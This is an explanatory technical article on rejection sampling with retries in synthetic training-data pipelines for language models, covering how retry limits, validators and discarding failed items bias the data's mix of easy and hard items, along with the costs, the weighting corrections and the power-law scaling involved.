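# Rejection sampling with retries in synthetic data pipelines: yield, cost and the bias of discarding failures

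## What a generate, validate and retry pipeline does

Rejection sampling with retries uses a language model to make training data. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and a check accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Accepted answers become training examples, and the pipeline discards rejected answers and any prompt on which every attempt failed. Developers use the method to make worked solutions to mathematics problems, calls to software functions, structured documents and recordings of tool-using agents. The name comes from an older statistical technique, but pipelines seldom meet all the conditions under which the two procedures are exactly equivalent, most often because they limit the number of attempts.

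### One item through the loop

Suppose a pipeline is working through a list of school word problems with known answers and reaches this one: "A bakery bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls, and 9 rolls burn. How many can it sell?" The known answer is 159. The problem is an *item*, one thing the pipeline needs data for. In other pipelines, an item may be an open-ended prompt or a slot in a table of topics. The model writes a *candidate* solution that miscalculates 14 times 12 as 158, subtracts 9 and answers 149. A *validator*, here a few lines of code that compare the final number with 159, rejects it. An *attempt* consists of generating one candidate and checking it.

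The pipeline then sends the same prompt again. Because the model picks its words with some randomness, the second candidate differs from the first. It leaves out the burnt rolls and gives 168. The third reaches 159, so the pipeline writes the problem and that solution to the data set and moves to the next item. With a *retry limit* K of two, the pipeline would have left the bakery problem out of the data set.

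This item took three attempts to produce one accepted candidate, an *attempt yield* of one third. Its *item yield*, the share of items that end with at least one accepted candidate, is 100 percent. A pipeline can therefore discard most of its attempts and still get an accepted candidate for every item. Both yields depend on the *pass probability* p, the chance that one attempt at a given item is correct, which varies with both the item and the model. A strong model may have a p near 1 on the bakery problem and near 0.01 on a competition problem in the same list.

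### The statistical technique behind the name

Classical rejection sampling, which John von Neumann used, solves a problem that looks different from the pipeline's. A statistician wants random draws from a distribution f but can only draw from another distribution, q. She picks a constant M large enough that f(x) ≤ M·q(x) for every x, draws x from q, and accepts it with probability f(x)/(M·q(x)). If she rejects it, she draws again. This discards the surplus of values that q produces too often, so the accepted draws follow f exactly. Each accepted draw takes M draws from q on average.

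A yes/no validator turns out to be a special case. Write a(y) for the probability that the model answers a given prompt with y, and let b(y) be 1 if y passes and 0 if it fails. With an error-free validator, p is the sum of a(y)·b(y) over all possible answers. The natural target is the model's own distribution with the failures cut out and the rest scaled up to sum to one:

g(y) = a(y)·b(y) / p

With q = a, f = g and M = 1/p, the acceptance probability g(y)/(M·a(y)) reduces to b(y), so the sampler accepts all passing candidates and no others. Summing over attempts gives the same distribution, since the probability of t failures followed by an accepted y is (1 − p)^t·a(y)·b(y), and these probabilities add up to g(y) over all t. Drawing until a candidate passes therefore samples exactly from the model's distribution conditioned on passing.

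*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves this and adds that g is the closest distribution to the original model among all those that never fail the check. The distance, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is −log p, which is one bit if half the candidates pass and about ten bits if one in a thousand does. The relative probabilities of passing outputs don't change, so if the model writes one correct solution nine times as often as another, the accepted data will show the same nine-to-one ratio. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that conditioning is the only method with this property, but the expected number of draws per accepted output grows as 1/p. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a formal grammar that only 2 of 500 outputs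 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied, or about 250 draws for each accepted output.

The guarantee applies only to the data, not to a model trained on it. Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning never reduces the probability of any output to exactly zero, so a model trained on perfectly filtered text can still produce the text that the filter removed.

### What the retry limit changes

With at most K attempts, the sum above stops after K terms, and the probability that the loop delivers y becomes g(y) × (1 − (1 − p)^K). The second factor is the item's *survival probability*, which does not depend on y. The limit therefore affects only whether an item survives, and if it does, its accepted candidate still follows g.

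The limit reweights items because p differs between them. If every item had the same p, the limit would be harmless. Let w(x) be the share of item x in the input list, s(x) its survival probability, and g(y|x) its conditioned distribution. The accepted pairs then follow a distribution proportional to w(x)·s(x)·g(y|x).

At K = 1, s(x) equals p(x), and the result is an exact rejection sample of problem-answer pairs, as if each problem and answer were drawn together and kept only if the pair passed. Problems are weighted in proportion to p(x), so easier ones count for more. As K grows, s(x) approaches 1 for every problem the model can solve at all, and the mix of problems moves back toward that of the input list. Whether a given K biases the data therefore depends on which of these two distributions the designer wanted. Most designers probably wanted the input list's mix and get something between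 the two.

Retries can't be unlimited either, because an item with p = 0 would keep the loop running forever. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a method for spending more attempts on hard mathematics problems, caps the number of raw samples per problem for this reason and keeps any correct answers found by then.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent. They are not under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word, so a retry returns the same text. They are also not independent in a *repair*, in which the model sees its failed candidate and the reason it failed. A repair is more useful than a greedy retry, but the accepted output no longer follows g.

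### Three schemes with the same name

The loop described so far keeps the first candidate that passes and moves on to the next item. In much of the literature on mathematical reasoning, rejection sampling instead means drawing a fixed number M of candidates for every item and keeping all that pass. Tong and colleagues define it this way, as does *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), which gives M = 10 as an example.

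In work on training from human preferences, "rejection sampling" has a third meaning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that the term there usually means best-of-N, which is drawing N candidates, scoring them with a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences), and keeping the top one or few. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) puts both names in a single heading. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes them by how the selected outputs are used. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the model on them, while best-of-N only returns them to the user.

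The choice of scheme matters more than the shared name suggests. Take an easy item with p = 0.9 and a hard one with p = 0.1, and allow ten candidates for each. Simple arithmetic gives the expected number of training pairs:

| Scheme | Easy item | Hard item | Which candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first pass | 1.00 | 0.65 | follow g |
| Keep every pass | 9 | 1 | follow g |
| Keep the best scored | 1 | 1 | lean towards high scores |

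Keeping every candidate that passes produces a nine to one ratio of easy to hard examples, compared with about three to two when only the first pass is kept. Keeping the candidate with the best score loses no items, but it adds an incorrect candidate to the data whenever all ten are wrong, which has a 35 percent chance of happening for the hard item.

Best-of-N also distorts the choice among candidates for the same item. If F is the chance that a random candidate scores lower than candidate y, selection multiplies the probability of y by N·F^(N−1), ignoring ties. With N = 10, a candidate with the median score becomes about fifty times rarer, and one at the very top becomes ten times more common. Selection therefore also favors candidates that exploit any weakness in the reward model. To counter this, Liu and colleagues restore the classical accept step, accepting a candidate with reward r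 with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. This method accepts nearly every candidate when β is large and reduces to best-of-N as β approaches zero.

Real pipelines combine these schemes. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples five reasoning traces for each user history and accepts any trace with positive predictive utility. Almost all the traces passed. Rejection alone improved the trained model only a little, and the gain came from ranking the five traces.

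### Kinds of validator

The validators that need the least compute check only form. NVIDIA's *Structured Outputs for Nemotron* describes a pipeline for data in formats such as JSON. Code first tries to parse each candidate, then compares it with a schema, a formal description of the fields it must contain. The pipeline draws three candidates per record and keeps the best valid one. If none is valid, it chooses one using a rule of thumb based on parsing and length, so it never loses a record but may keep a candidate that failed validation.

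Linters, programs that inspect code without running it, go slightly further. Data Designer, NVIDIA's library for synthetic data, has a Python linter that fails records with syntax errors or undefined names but allows warnings, according to NVIDIA's *Validators*. A function that sorts incorrectly would still pass, so catching that error requires running the code, usually against unit tests. For mathematics, the standard validator compares the model's answer with a known correct one, as in the bakery example. When there is no reference answer, pipelines use a second language model or people to judge the output.

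Developers often chain validators so that the ones that need the least compute run first. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) generated 40,000 function calls with each of four models and checked them in three stages: a format check, execution, and a model judge that compared the result with the user's request. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B, 4,311 candidates failed the format check, 15,496 failed execution and 6,424 failed the judge's check, which left 34 percent. For the much larger DeepSeek-V2-Chat, 84 percent passed all three stages. The judge rejected nearly a third of the smaller model's calls that ran without error, and a pipeline that stopped at execution would have kept them.

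### The retry limit in library documentation

In practice K has a default value that many users will never change. NVIDIA's *Architecture & Performance*, a guide to Data Designer, documents default limits of 5 full restarts of the conversation with the model and 0 corrections within a conversation. Each restart is a fresh attempt, so the defaults amount to K = 6, counting the first try, with no repairs. The guide suggests 7 restarts and 2 corrections for strict schemas, and 3 restarts for simple text.

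It also recommends fewer restarts when most records finish fast and a few are very slow. This is sensible for throughput, but the slow records are likely to include the hard items, and lowering the limit removes them. A run can end with fewer records than the user requested. The library reports both counts, which show how many records are missing but not what kind.

Instructor, a Python library for getting structured output from models, counts differently. Its *Retry Logic with Tenacity* explains that `max_retries=2` allows three calls, since the first is not a retry. Its retries are repairs, because the library adds the validation error to the prompt before the next call. The software that sends the requests has its own `max_retries` setting for network failures, so a single extraction can take four network requests but only two attempts. "Three retries" in a paper or log may therefore mean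 K = 3, K = 4, or something unrelated to validation.

### From STaR to routine use

The best-known early form of the method is the Self-Taught Reasoner. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write one greedy chain of reasoning for each training question (K = 1). The researchers kept the chains that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. The model eventually stopped solving new problems because the ones it failed on were discarded and contributed nothing to training. To address this, they added a second pass that gave the model the correct answer as a hint. With that pass, the method scored 72.5 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0 percent for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

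Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name *rejection fine-tuning* in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They drew 100 candidates for each problem in GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school training problems, removed those with wrong answers or calculations, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters produced 53.3 correct solutions per problem but only 5.25 distinct ones. The better 33-billion-parameter model had a much higher attempt yield, with 88.7 correct solutions per problem, but only 2.78 were distinct, about half as many as the smaller model produced.

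In 2025, *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* described the technique as widely used for mathematical reasoning, and it has since become a routine step before other kinds of training. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) use it as an optional step before reinforcement learning for agents that answer questions about weather data. They keep only runs that earned full credit and opened the required tool, and they keep at most two per question, preferring those with fewer errors, turns and tokens.

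### Where the data can go wrong

Each distortion corresponds to a factor in the expression w(x)·s(x)·g(y|x). The factor s(x) changes the mix of items and therefore the *coverage* of the data, meaning how much of the intended range of topics and difficulty it includes. The factor g(y|x) determines the mix of candidates within each item. At best, it reproduces the model's biases, including a bias toward one way of solving a problem, and scoring candidates or removing duplicates changes it further.

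g includes b, the validator's verdict, which the derivation assumed was always correct. A real validator can produce *false acceptances* and *false rejections*. The validator in the bakery example compares a single number, so it will accept a solution that reaches 159 through two mistakes that cancel out, and it may reject a correct solution that ends in "a hundred and fifty-nine".

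## How the retry limit decides which items survive

A pipeline loses an item only when all K attempts at it fail, which for independent attempts has probability (1 − p)^K. The survival probability is therefore

s = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An item that passes each attempt with probability p = 0.3 survives 30 percent of the time when the limit is K = 1 attempt, 66 percent at K = 3 and 97 percent at K = 10. An item with p = 0.02 needs a limit of 35 attempts for an even chance of surviving and 114 for a 90 percent chance.

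The retry limit K acts as a soft threshold on an item's pass probability p, near p = 1/K. If p is far below 1/K, the survival probability s is close to K·p, so an item that is half as likely to pass is also half as likely to survive. If p is several times 1/K, s is close to 1, so an item with p = 0.5 survives almost as often as one with p = 0.9.

Raising the limit from K to K + 1 increases an item's survival probability by p(1 − p)^K, the chance that the first K attempts fail and the new one passes. This gain is largest at p = 1/(K + 1), because much easier items have usually passed already and much harder ones will probably fail again. A fourth attempt therefore raises survival most for items with p = 0.25, and a hundredth for items with p = 0.01.

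An item's weight in the accepted data is w·s, where w is its share of the input list and s is its chance of being accepted within the retry limit. Items with a pass probability p of zero are never accepted, however many attempts are allowed. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) states that as k grows, pass@k (the share of items solved at least once in k attempts) approaches the share of items with p > 0.

In *CasualSynth*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove that the same weighting holds for retries with feedback, where p can change from one attempt to the next. In their pipeline, a language model writes texts such as clinical notes around preset facts.

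### Three item types at four retry limits

In a hypothetical input list, a third of the items are easy (p = 0.9), a third are medium (p = 0.3) and a third are hard (p = 0.02). The figures below are calculated from the formula, assuming independent attempts and a validator that makes no errors. The first three percentage columns show the make-up of the accepted data, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

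| Retry limit | Easy | Medium | Hard | Item yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 74% | 25% | 2% | 41% |
| K = 3 | 58% | 38% | 3% | 57% |
| K = 10 | 46% | 45% | 8% | 72% |
| K = 100 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 96% |

Three attempts are enough to collect practically all the easy items. By K = 10 nearly all the medium items have been accepted too, and beyond that nearly every newly accepted item is hard. The overall item yield doesn't show that the losses are uneven. At K = 10 the yield is 72 percent, and the pipeline has lost 82 percent of the hard items, 3 percent of the medium ones and almost none of the easy ones.

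Any property that varies with difficulty shifts with the mix of accepted items. Suppose that easy, medium and hard solutions take 4, 8 and 20 steps. The average over the input list is 10.7 steps, but the accepted solutions average 5.2 steps at K = 1, 7.2 at K = 10 and 10.2 at K = 100. At K = 1, the solutions in the training data would be about half as long on average as those for the full input list, even though the validator does not check length.

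When a retry loop discards the items that never pass, the average of any measurement shifts by exactly its covariance with survival, divided by the item yield. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives this formula for tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Those tests keep only the correctly answered cases, so the formula uses correctness instead of survival and the share of correct cases instead of item yield. The derivation is plain algebra, so it holds equally for a retry loop.

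*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a method that cycles repeatedly through unsolved problems, that an item's weight among those still unsolved after n failed attempts is w·(1 − p)^n. In the example, the share of hard items among the discards rises from 55 percent at K = 1 to 73 percent at K = 3 and 97 percent at K = 10. The average pass probability among unsolved items drops from 0.41 at the start to 0.10 after three failures and 0.03 after ten. A run of failures is therefore evidence that an item is hard, even when nobody has labeled its difficulty.

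None of this leveling requires feedback, although Cheng and colleagues imply that it does. They measure the distortion of the mix by the variance of the survival probability divided by its squared mean, which is zero when all items survive equally often. They then argue that retries reduce this measure except when the pass probability stays the same from one attempt to the next. The exception is wrong. In the example p never changes, yet the measure falls from 0.81 at K = 1 to 0.28 at K = 10. Dividing s by p shows why:

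s/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(K − 1)

This sum is larger for smaller p, so even retrying without feedback raises the survival rate of hard items by a larger factor than that of easy ones. Feedback may balance the mix of hard and easy items faster.

### Why the solutions to one item keep their proportions

Raising the retry limit K makes a hard item more likely to enter the data, but it doesn't change g, the model's distribution over the item's passing candidates. Suppose a hard item has two correct solutions, one algebraic and one geometric, and a single attempt produces them with probabilities 0.018 and 0.002. At K = 1, those are also their chances of ending up in the data. At K = 100, the chances rise to 78 and 9 percent, but the ratio is still nine to one because the loop stops at the first candidate that passes, and that candidate is nine times as likely to be algebraic.

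The proportions hold because the number of attempts an item needs is independent of which candidate passes. An algorithm by Propp and Wilson for drawing exact samples in statistical physics, examined by Fill (1998) in *An Interruptible Algorithm for Perfect Sampling via Markov Chains*, lacks this property. Its running time depends on the sample it will return, so a user who abandons long runs underrepresents the samples that take longest. Fill called this "user-impatience bias" and designed an alternative, based on rejection sampling, that avoids it. A retry loop also avoids the bias within each item, but the limit introduces it across items by cutting off hard items, which take longer.

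The independence also requires the limit to count attempts rather than seconds or tokens. If a pipeline gives each item a fixed amount of time or text, a long correct solution is less likely to finish than a short one, so the accepted solutions are shorter on average than they would be under g. Raising the sampling temperature after each failure also breaks the independence, as repairs do, because later attempts then draw from a different distribution.

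### Drawing a fixed number and keeping every pass

If a pipeline draws M candidates for every item and keeps every one that passes, an item with pass rate p contributes M·p examples on average. With M = 10, the easy, medium and hard items in the example contribute 9, 3 and 0.2 examples. With M = 100, they contribute 90, 30 and 2. The mix is 74/25/2 percent for any M, the same as at K = 1.

Raising M from 10 to 100 increases the share of hard items with at least one accepted solution from 18 percent to 87 percent. But the easy items gain examples just as fast, so a hard problem that enters the data has only a couple of solutions, compared with dozens for each easy one. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) identify this bias toward easy prompts as a weakness of the common practice of drawing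 the same number of responses for each prompt.

One remedy is to downsample the data afterwards. The paper *OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024), which introduces a set of 1.8 million solutions to math problems, compares two ways to do this. "Naive" downsampling picks from all problem-solution pairs with equal probability, which keeps the tilt toward easy problems. "Fair" downsampling cycles through the problems, taking one remaining solution from each. After one round, the example's mix at M = 100 becomes 35/35/30, the same as a first-pass loop with K = 100. In later rounds the hard problems run out of solutions first, and the mix moves back toward 74/25/2.

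Another remedy is to stop drawing for an item once it has enough solutions. The Uniform strategy of Tong and colleagues samples each problem until it has a set number of correct solutions (40 in their data set) or reaches the cap on draws. Their Prop2Diff strategy sets the target in proportion to a problem's failure rate, so that hard problems end up with more solutions than easy ones.

The target and the cap together determine the mix. For a limit of 100 draws per item, the three-type example gives:

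| Scheme | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first pass | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Stop at four passes | 40% | 40% | 19% |
| Keep every pass | 74% | 25% | 2% |

When the target is four solutions per problem, a hard item averages only 1.9, because sampling usually hits the retry cap first. Raising the target without raising the cap therefore shifts the data back toward easy items.

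### Replacing discarded items

A pipeline that has to deliver a certain number of examples can replace each discarded item with a fresh one from the same source. This fills the data set but leaves its mix as it was, because the fresh items pass through the same filter. Suppose the target is 10,000 examples from the three-type list at K = 3. The pipeline tries about 17,500 items and discards 7,500 to reach the target. The finished set contains 343 hard items, whereas an unbiased set would contain 3,333. Someone who sees only the finished file cannot tell that any items were discarded.

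Survey researchers face a similar problem when they replace people who do not respond. David Chapman of the US Bureau of the Census warned that substitution can lead researchers to overestimate the response rate substantially and to underestimate the potential for bias. He still considered it potentially useful if researchers control the process and identify the substitutes. A pipeline can identify its substitutes by recording which accepted items are replacements and which items they replaced.

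The loss can occur without any language model. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes the standard generator, which chooses random operations and numbers and keeps the expression if its value is a whole number from 1 to 99. Addition or subtraction gives a value in that range about 50 percent of the time, but multiplication or division only about 5 percent. For puzzles with a single operation, an even split between these two groups in the random draws becomes roughly ten to one in the data. The generator discards the whole expression and starts over, so K = 1 and each failure is replaced by a new item. If it kept the operation and redrew only the numbers until they fitted, it would be retrying the same item, and the split would stay even.

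### Category quotas

Quotas are stronger than replacement. The designer sets a number of examples for each category, and the pipeline keeps trying items in that category until it reaches that number. With equal quotas for the easy, medium and hard types in the example, each type would make up exactly a third of the data. But real categories are more often topics or formats, and p varies within them.

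Suppose half the problems in a geometry category have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.02. With K = 3 and a quota of 1,000, the pipeline delivers about 944 of the easier problems and 56 of the harder ones. The category meets its quota exactly, but the selection within it is as severe as it would be without a quota.

*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline for writing reference answers that must satisfy every criterion on a list. It allows up to five rounds of checking and revision, and the average is 2.3. The pipeline discards queries that still fail, most of which have complex sets of criteria that interact or conflict. A topic quota could easily hide this loss, because it would refill each topic with simpler queries and leave the topic counts unchanged.

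Even categories meant to capture difficulty may capture only part of it. Pan and Pan found that restricting their test to correct answers raised the score of the model GLM-5.3 on arithmetic problems by 7.4 percentage points. They then grouped the problems by number of editable operations and split the covariance behind this gap into a part between groups and a part within them. The part between groups accounted for 42.8 percent of the gap, and for as little as 21.9 percent in other runs. They studied evaluation rather than training data, but the same split applies to quotas, which control only the part between groups.

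### Weighting the survivors

Discarded items are a form of missing data, and the standard statistical correction is to weight each accepted item by 1/s, where s is its probability of surviving. An item that survives a quarter of the time gets a weight of 4 when it does. Each item's expected weight is therefore s × 1/s = 1, whatever its difficulty, so the weighted data match the input list in expectation.

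*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) shows that reweighting of this kind recovers the original distribution exactly if the selection probabilities are known and none is zero. It also notes that a training algorithm needs these probabilities only for the selected examples. For the scheme that keeps every pass, Yao and colleagues prove that the training signal is unbiased if each accepted solution's contribution is divided by n·p, where n is the number of draws for its prompt and p is the probability that a draw passes. Dividing by the number of accepted solutions is simpler, but it equalizes only the prompts that have at least one.

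Weighting the survivors adds noise. In the example at K = 3, the weights are 1.0 for easy items, 1.5 for medium ones and 17 for hard ones. With 1,000 items of each type, about 59 hard items survive and represent all 1,000. Effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is a common measure of the resulting loss of precision. Here 1,715 accepted items have an effective sample size of about 460. At K = 10 the largest weight drops to 5.5, and the effective size rises to 1,200 out of 2,155. More attempts therefore complement weighting, since each additional hard survivor reduces the weight the others need.

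The correction stops working for items with p near zero. Suppose 1,000 items have p = 0.0001 and K is 10. On average only one of them survives, with a weight of about 1,000, and there is a 37 percent chance that none do. The weighted mix is therefore correct on average over many runs but often badly wrong in a single run. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites a finding that errors from weighting can become excessive when selection is strong.

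If p is exactly zero, there is nothing to weight. Cheng and colleagues consider this case unlikely because a model that samples with some randomness gives every text a probability above zero, though they concede that this probability may be "astronomically small". But their pipeline uses nucleus sampling, which removes the least probable words at each step, so it may be unable to produce some correct texts.

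The National Academies' *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes two views of nonresponse that correspond to this distinction. In the first, everyone has a nonzero chance of responding. Weighting suits this view. In the second, the population contains a fixed group of nonrespondents, and the bias depends on how much their average differs from the respondents' average. An item the model can never solve fits the second view, and only a different generator or a human author can supply its answer.

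Drawing more samples for prompts with very low acceptance rates is not always helpful. Yao and colleagues point out that an extremely low rate can also come from an error in the reference answer. Their method deliberately draws fewer samples for such prompts, since the few that pass would make training unstable. This protects against bad labels but also means fewer attempts at valid problems that are very hard, because the acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish them from problems with wrong reference answers.

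### Why the failures need a log

All these weights depend on p, and estimating p from the accepted data alone is misleading. At K = 3, the hard items that survive take an average of two attempts. Dividing acceptances by attempts for these items alone would give a p of 0.50 instead of 0.02, and a weight of 1.1 instead of 17. Including the failed attempts on discarded items corrects the estimate. For example, 1,000 hard items use about 2,940 attempts and produce 59 acceptances, which gives 0.02.

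Estimates for a single item need more care. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that inserting an estimated p into the survival formula gives a biased answer. With p = 0.5 and K = 2, for example, the true survival probability is 0.75, but an estimate of p from two attempts leads to 0.625 on average. An established alternative draws a fixed number n of candidates, counts the c correct ones and computes

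1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that K candidates picked from the n include a correct one, and it is unbiased as long as n is at least K. A loop that stops at the first pass does not produce such data, so a pipeline needs a separate trial run with a fixed number of draws. Yao and colleagues use one to estimate each prompt's acceptance rate before they distribute the main sampling budget.

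Some authors now publish part of this information. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the average number of responses its models needed to pass a filter and the number of prompts it dropped after five failed tries. These counts show the size of the loss, but a user also needs the dropped prompts themselves to learn which ones are missing or to compute weights. Cheng and colleagues save every failed item for this purpose.

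### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The survival formula assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely. Suppose a pipeline picks a prompt template at random for each item and reuses it for every retry. Sixty percent of the time, the template contains a misleading instruction and every attempt fails. Otherwise, each attempt passes with probability 0.75. The first attempt therefore passes 0.4 × 0.75 = 30 percent of the time, the same as for a medium item, and the formula predicts 97 percent survival at K = 10. Actual survival is 40 percent, because retrying with a misleading template never succeeds. Picking a new template at random for each attempt would make the attempts independent and raise survival to 97 percent.

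Shared causes are usually less absolute. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) models them by letting all attempts at an item share a pass rate that is itself random and follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If the average rate is m and the correlation between attempts is ρ, the distribution has parameters α = m(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that all n attempts fail is then

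Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + n)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For m = 0.3 and a modest correlation of 0.2, survival is 57 percent after three attempts and 83 percent after ten, compared with 66 and 97 percent under independence. The gap persists because the chance of total failure now shrinks only as a power of n, roughly n^(−α), and not exponentially.

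Using an average p for a mixed group of items causes the same error. In the three-type example, the average is 0.41, so the formula predicts an item yield of 99 percent at K = 10. Applying the formula to each type and then averaging gives the correct yield, 72 percent. Meir and colleagues show that the unsolved share also follows a power law when enough items have p near 0, even if the attempts at each item are fully independent. On a set of 164 programming problems, they estimated an exponent of 0.34 for a small Llama model. With that exponent, doubling the number of attempts reduces the number of unsolved problems by only about a fifth.

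Pipeline operators can avoid both errors by running a sample of items to the full retry limit, with the production templates and settings, and counting how many of each kind survive. The counts reflect any dependence between attempts, and comparing them with the formula's prediction for each item shows whether a shared cause affects the attempts.

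## What retries cost and where to stop

A retry loop always makes a first attempt at an item. It makes a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)², and so on up to the limit K. The expected number of attempts per item is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(K − 1) = (1 − (1 − p)^K) / p

An item that the model can never solve uses all K attempts. Dividing the formula by the survival probability, 1 − (1 − p)^K, gives the attempts per accepted item, which is 1/p for items of equal difficulty. At p = 0.02, the pipeline makes 50 attempts per accepted item on average whether K is 1 or 100, because a lower limit reduces attempts and acceptances in the same proportion. A lower limit reduces the attempts per accepted item only by shifting the data toward easier items.

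For a mixed list, the cost per accepted item is the total number of attempts divided by the total number of acceptances. The three-type example (equal shares of items with p = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02) gives these figures, again calculated from the formula:

| Retry limit | Attempts per listed item | Attempts per accepted item | Attempts per item gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | – |
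| K = 3 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| K = 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 16.5 |
| K = 100 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 48 |

The last column matters most for choosing a limit. Raising K from 10 to 100 takes about 48 attempts for each additional item accepted, even though the average across all accepted items at K = 100 is only 16.7. The expected number of attempts per new acceptance is 1 divided by the average pass probability of the items still unsolved. It is 2.5 in the first round, 10 in the fourth and 34 in the eleventh, and it levels off at 50 when only hard items remain. An operator can estimate this number from the log by dividing the latest round's attempts by its acceptances, and can stop when another item is no longer worth that many attempts.

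A low limit can waste a larger share of attempts than a high one. At K = 10, 63 percent of all attempts go to items that the pipeline discards. At K = 100, that share drops to 28 percent because most of the hard items eventually pass.

*PADMÉ* (2026) shows the same rise in cost in a real pipeline, which makes pairs of agent runs for testing the models that grade agents. It allowed up to three attempts for each of 1,125 combinations of task and grading criterion. Its two model judges accepted 68 percent of first attempts, 45 percent of second attempts and 36 percent of third attempts, so the average number of attempts per accepted pair rose from 1.5 in the first round to 2.8 in the third. Eleven percent of the combinations failed all three times, compared with the 3 percent expected if they had all shared the first-round pass rate. At about 1.4 cents per attempt, a third-round pair still cost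 only 4 cents, so cost was hardly a reason to stop at three attempts.

The formula can also help check whether p changes between attempts. The pipeline in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* revises reference answers for up to five rounds and uses 2.3 rounds on average. If p were constant, it would have to be about 0.4 to give that average, and 8 percent of items would fail all five rounds. If some items were harder than others, that figure would be higher. The reported failure rate is below 3 percent, so the chance of passing must rise from one round to the next.

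### Why the unsolved share falls so slowly

The chance that a single item remains unsolved after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, but the average over a large set of problems often falls much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* examined repeated attempts by Pythia language models at 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The chance of remaining unsolved fell exponentially for each problem, but the average followed a power law, shrinking in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative exponent.

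The explanation lies in the spread of p. Since k attempts act as a soft threshold near p = 1/k, the unsolved share is roughly the share of items below that point. Suppose that near zero the density of p is C·p^(b − 1), for some positive constants C and b. The share of items below 1/k is then proportional to k^(−b), and the exact calculation for large k gives

1 − pass@k ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is again the gamma function. A small b means that many items have a pass probability close to zero. The paper also proves the converse: under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density has this form near zero.

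*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives the same behavior by assuming that failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. The law does not always hold. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the theorem with a second case, in which the unsolved share falls faster than any power of k because the density of p falls exponentially near zero. The three-type example has no items below p = 0.02, so its unsolved share eventually falls exponentially, which is also faster than any power of k.

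The exponent determines how much a higher retry limit can help. Meir and colleagues estimate it at 0.34 for a small Llama model on programming problems, as noted above, and at 0.12 for a coding agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Halving the unsolved share takes about 8 times as many attempts with the first exponent and more than 300 times as many with the second.

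A pipeline can forecast pass@k at a high retry limit without running that many retries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proposes drawing a moderate number of samples per item, fitting a distribution to the pass counts, and calculating pass@k from it. The fit treats items with no passes as having an unknown pass rate too low for the sample to detect. On simulated data, this method estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. The forecast still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where a small sample provides the least information.

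A power law does more harm to a loop with no retry limit. Solving an item takes 1/p attempts on average, and when b is 1 or less, the average of 1/p over all items is infinite. The longer the run, the more likely it is to reach an item so hard that it uses up much of the remaining budget. Meir and colleagues prove that for b below 1, the number of items solved grows only as the budget raised to the power b. Doubling the budget then yields 27 percent more items when b is 0.34 and 9 percent more when it is 0.12. Any finite limit K removes this problem as long as fresh items remain, because no item can take more than K attempts.

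### Moving on after every failure

Meir and colleagues argue that pass@k is the wrong measure when many problems share one budget. They propose *coverage@cost*, the expected number of distinct problems solved for a given total number of attempts, tokens or dollars. Their method for raising it, Reset-and-Discard, tries the problem at the front of a queue up to τ times. It discards the problem once it is solved, or moves it to the back of the queue if every try fails.

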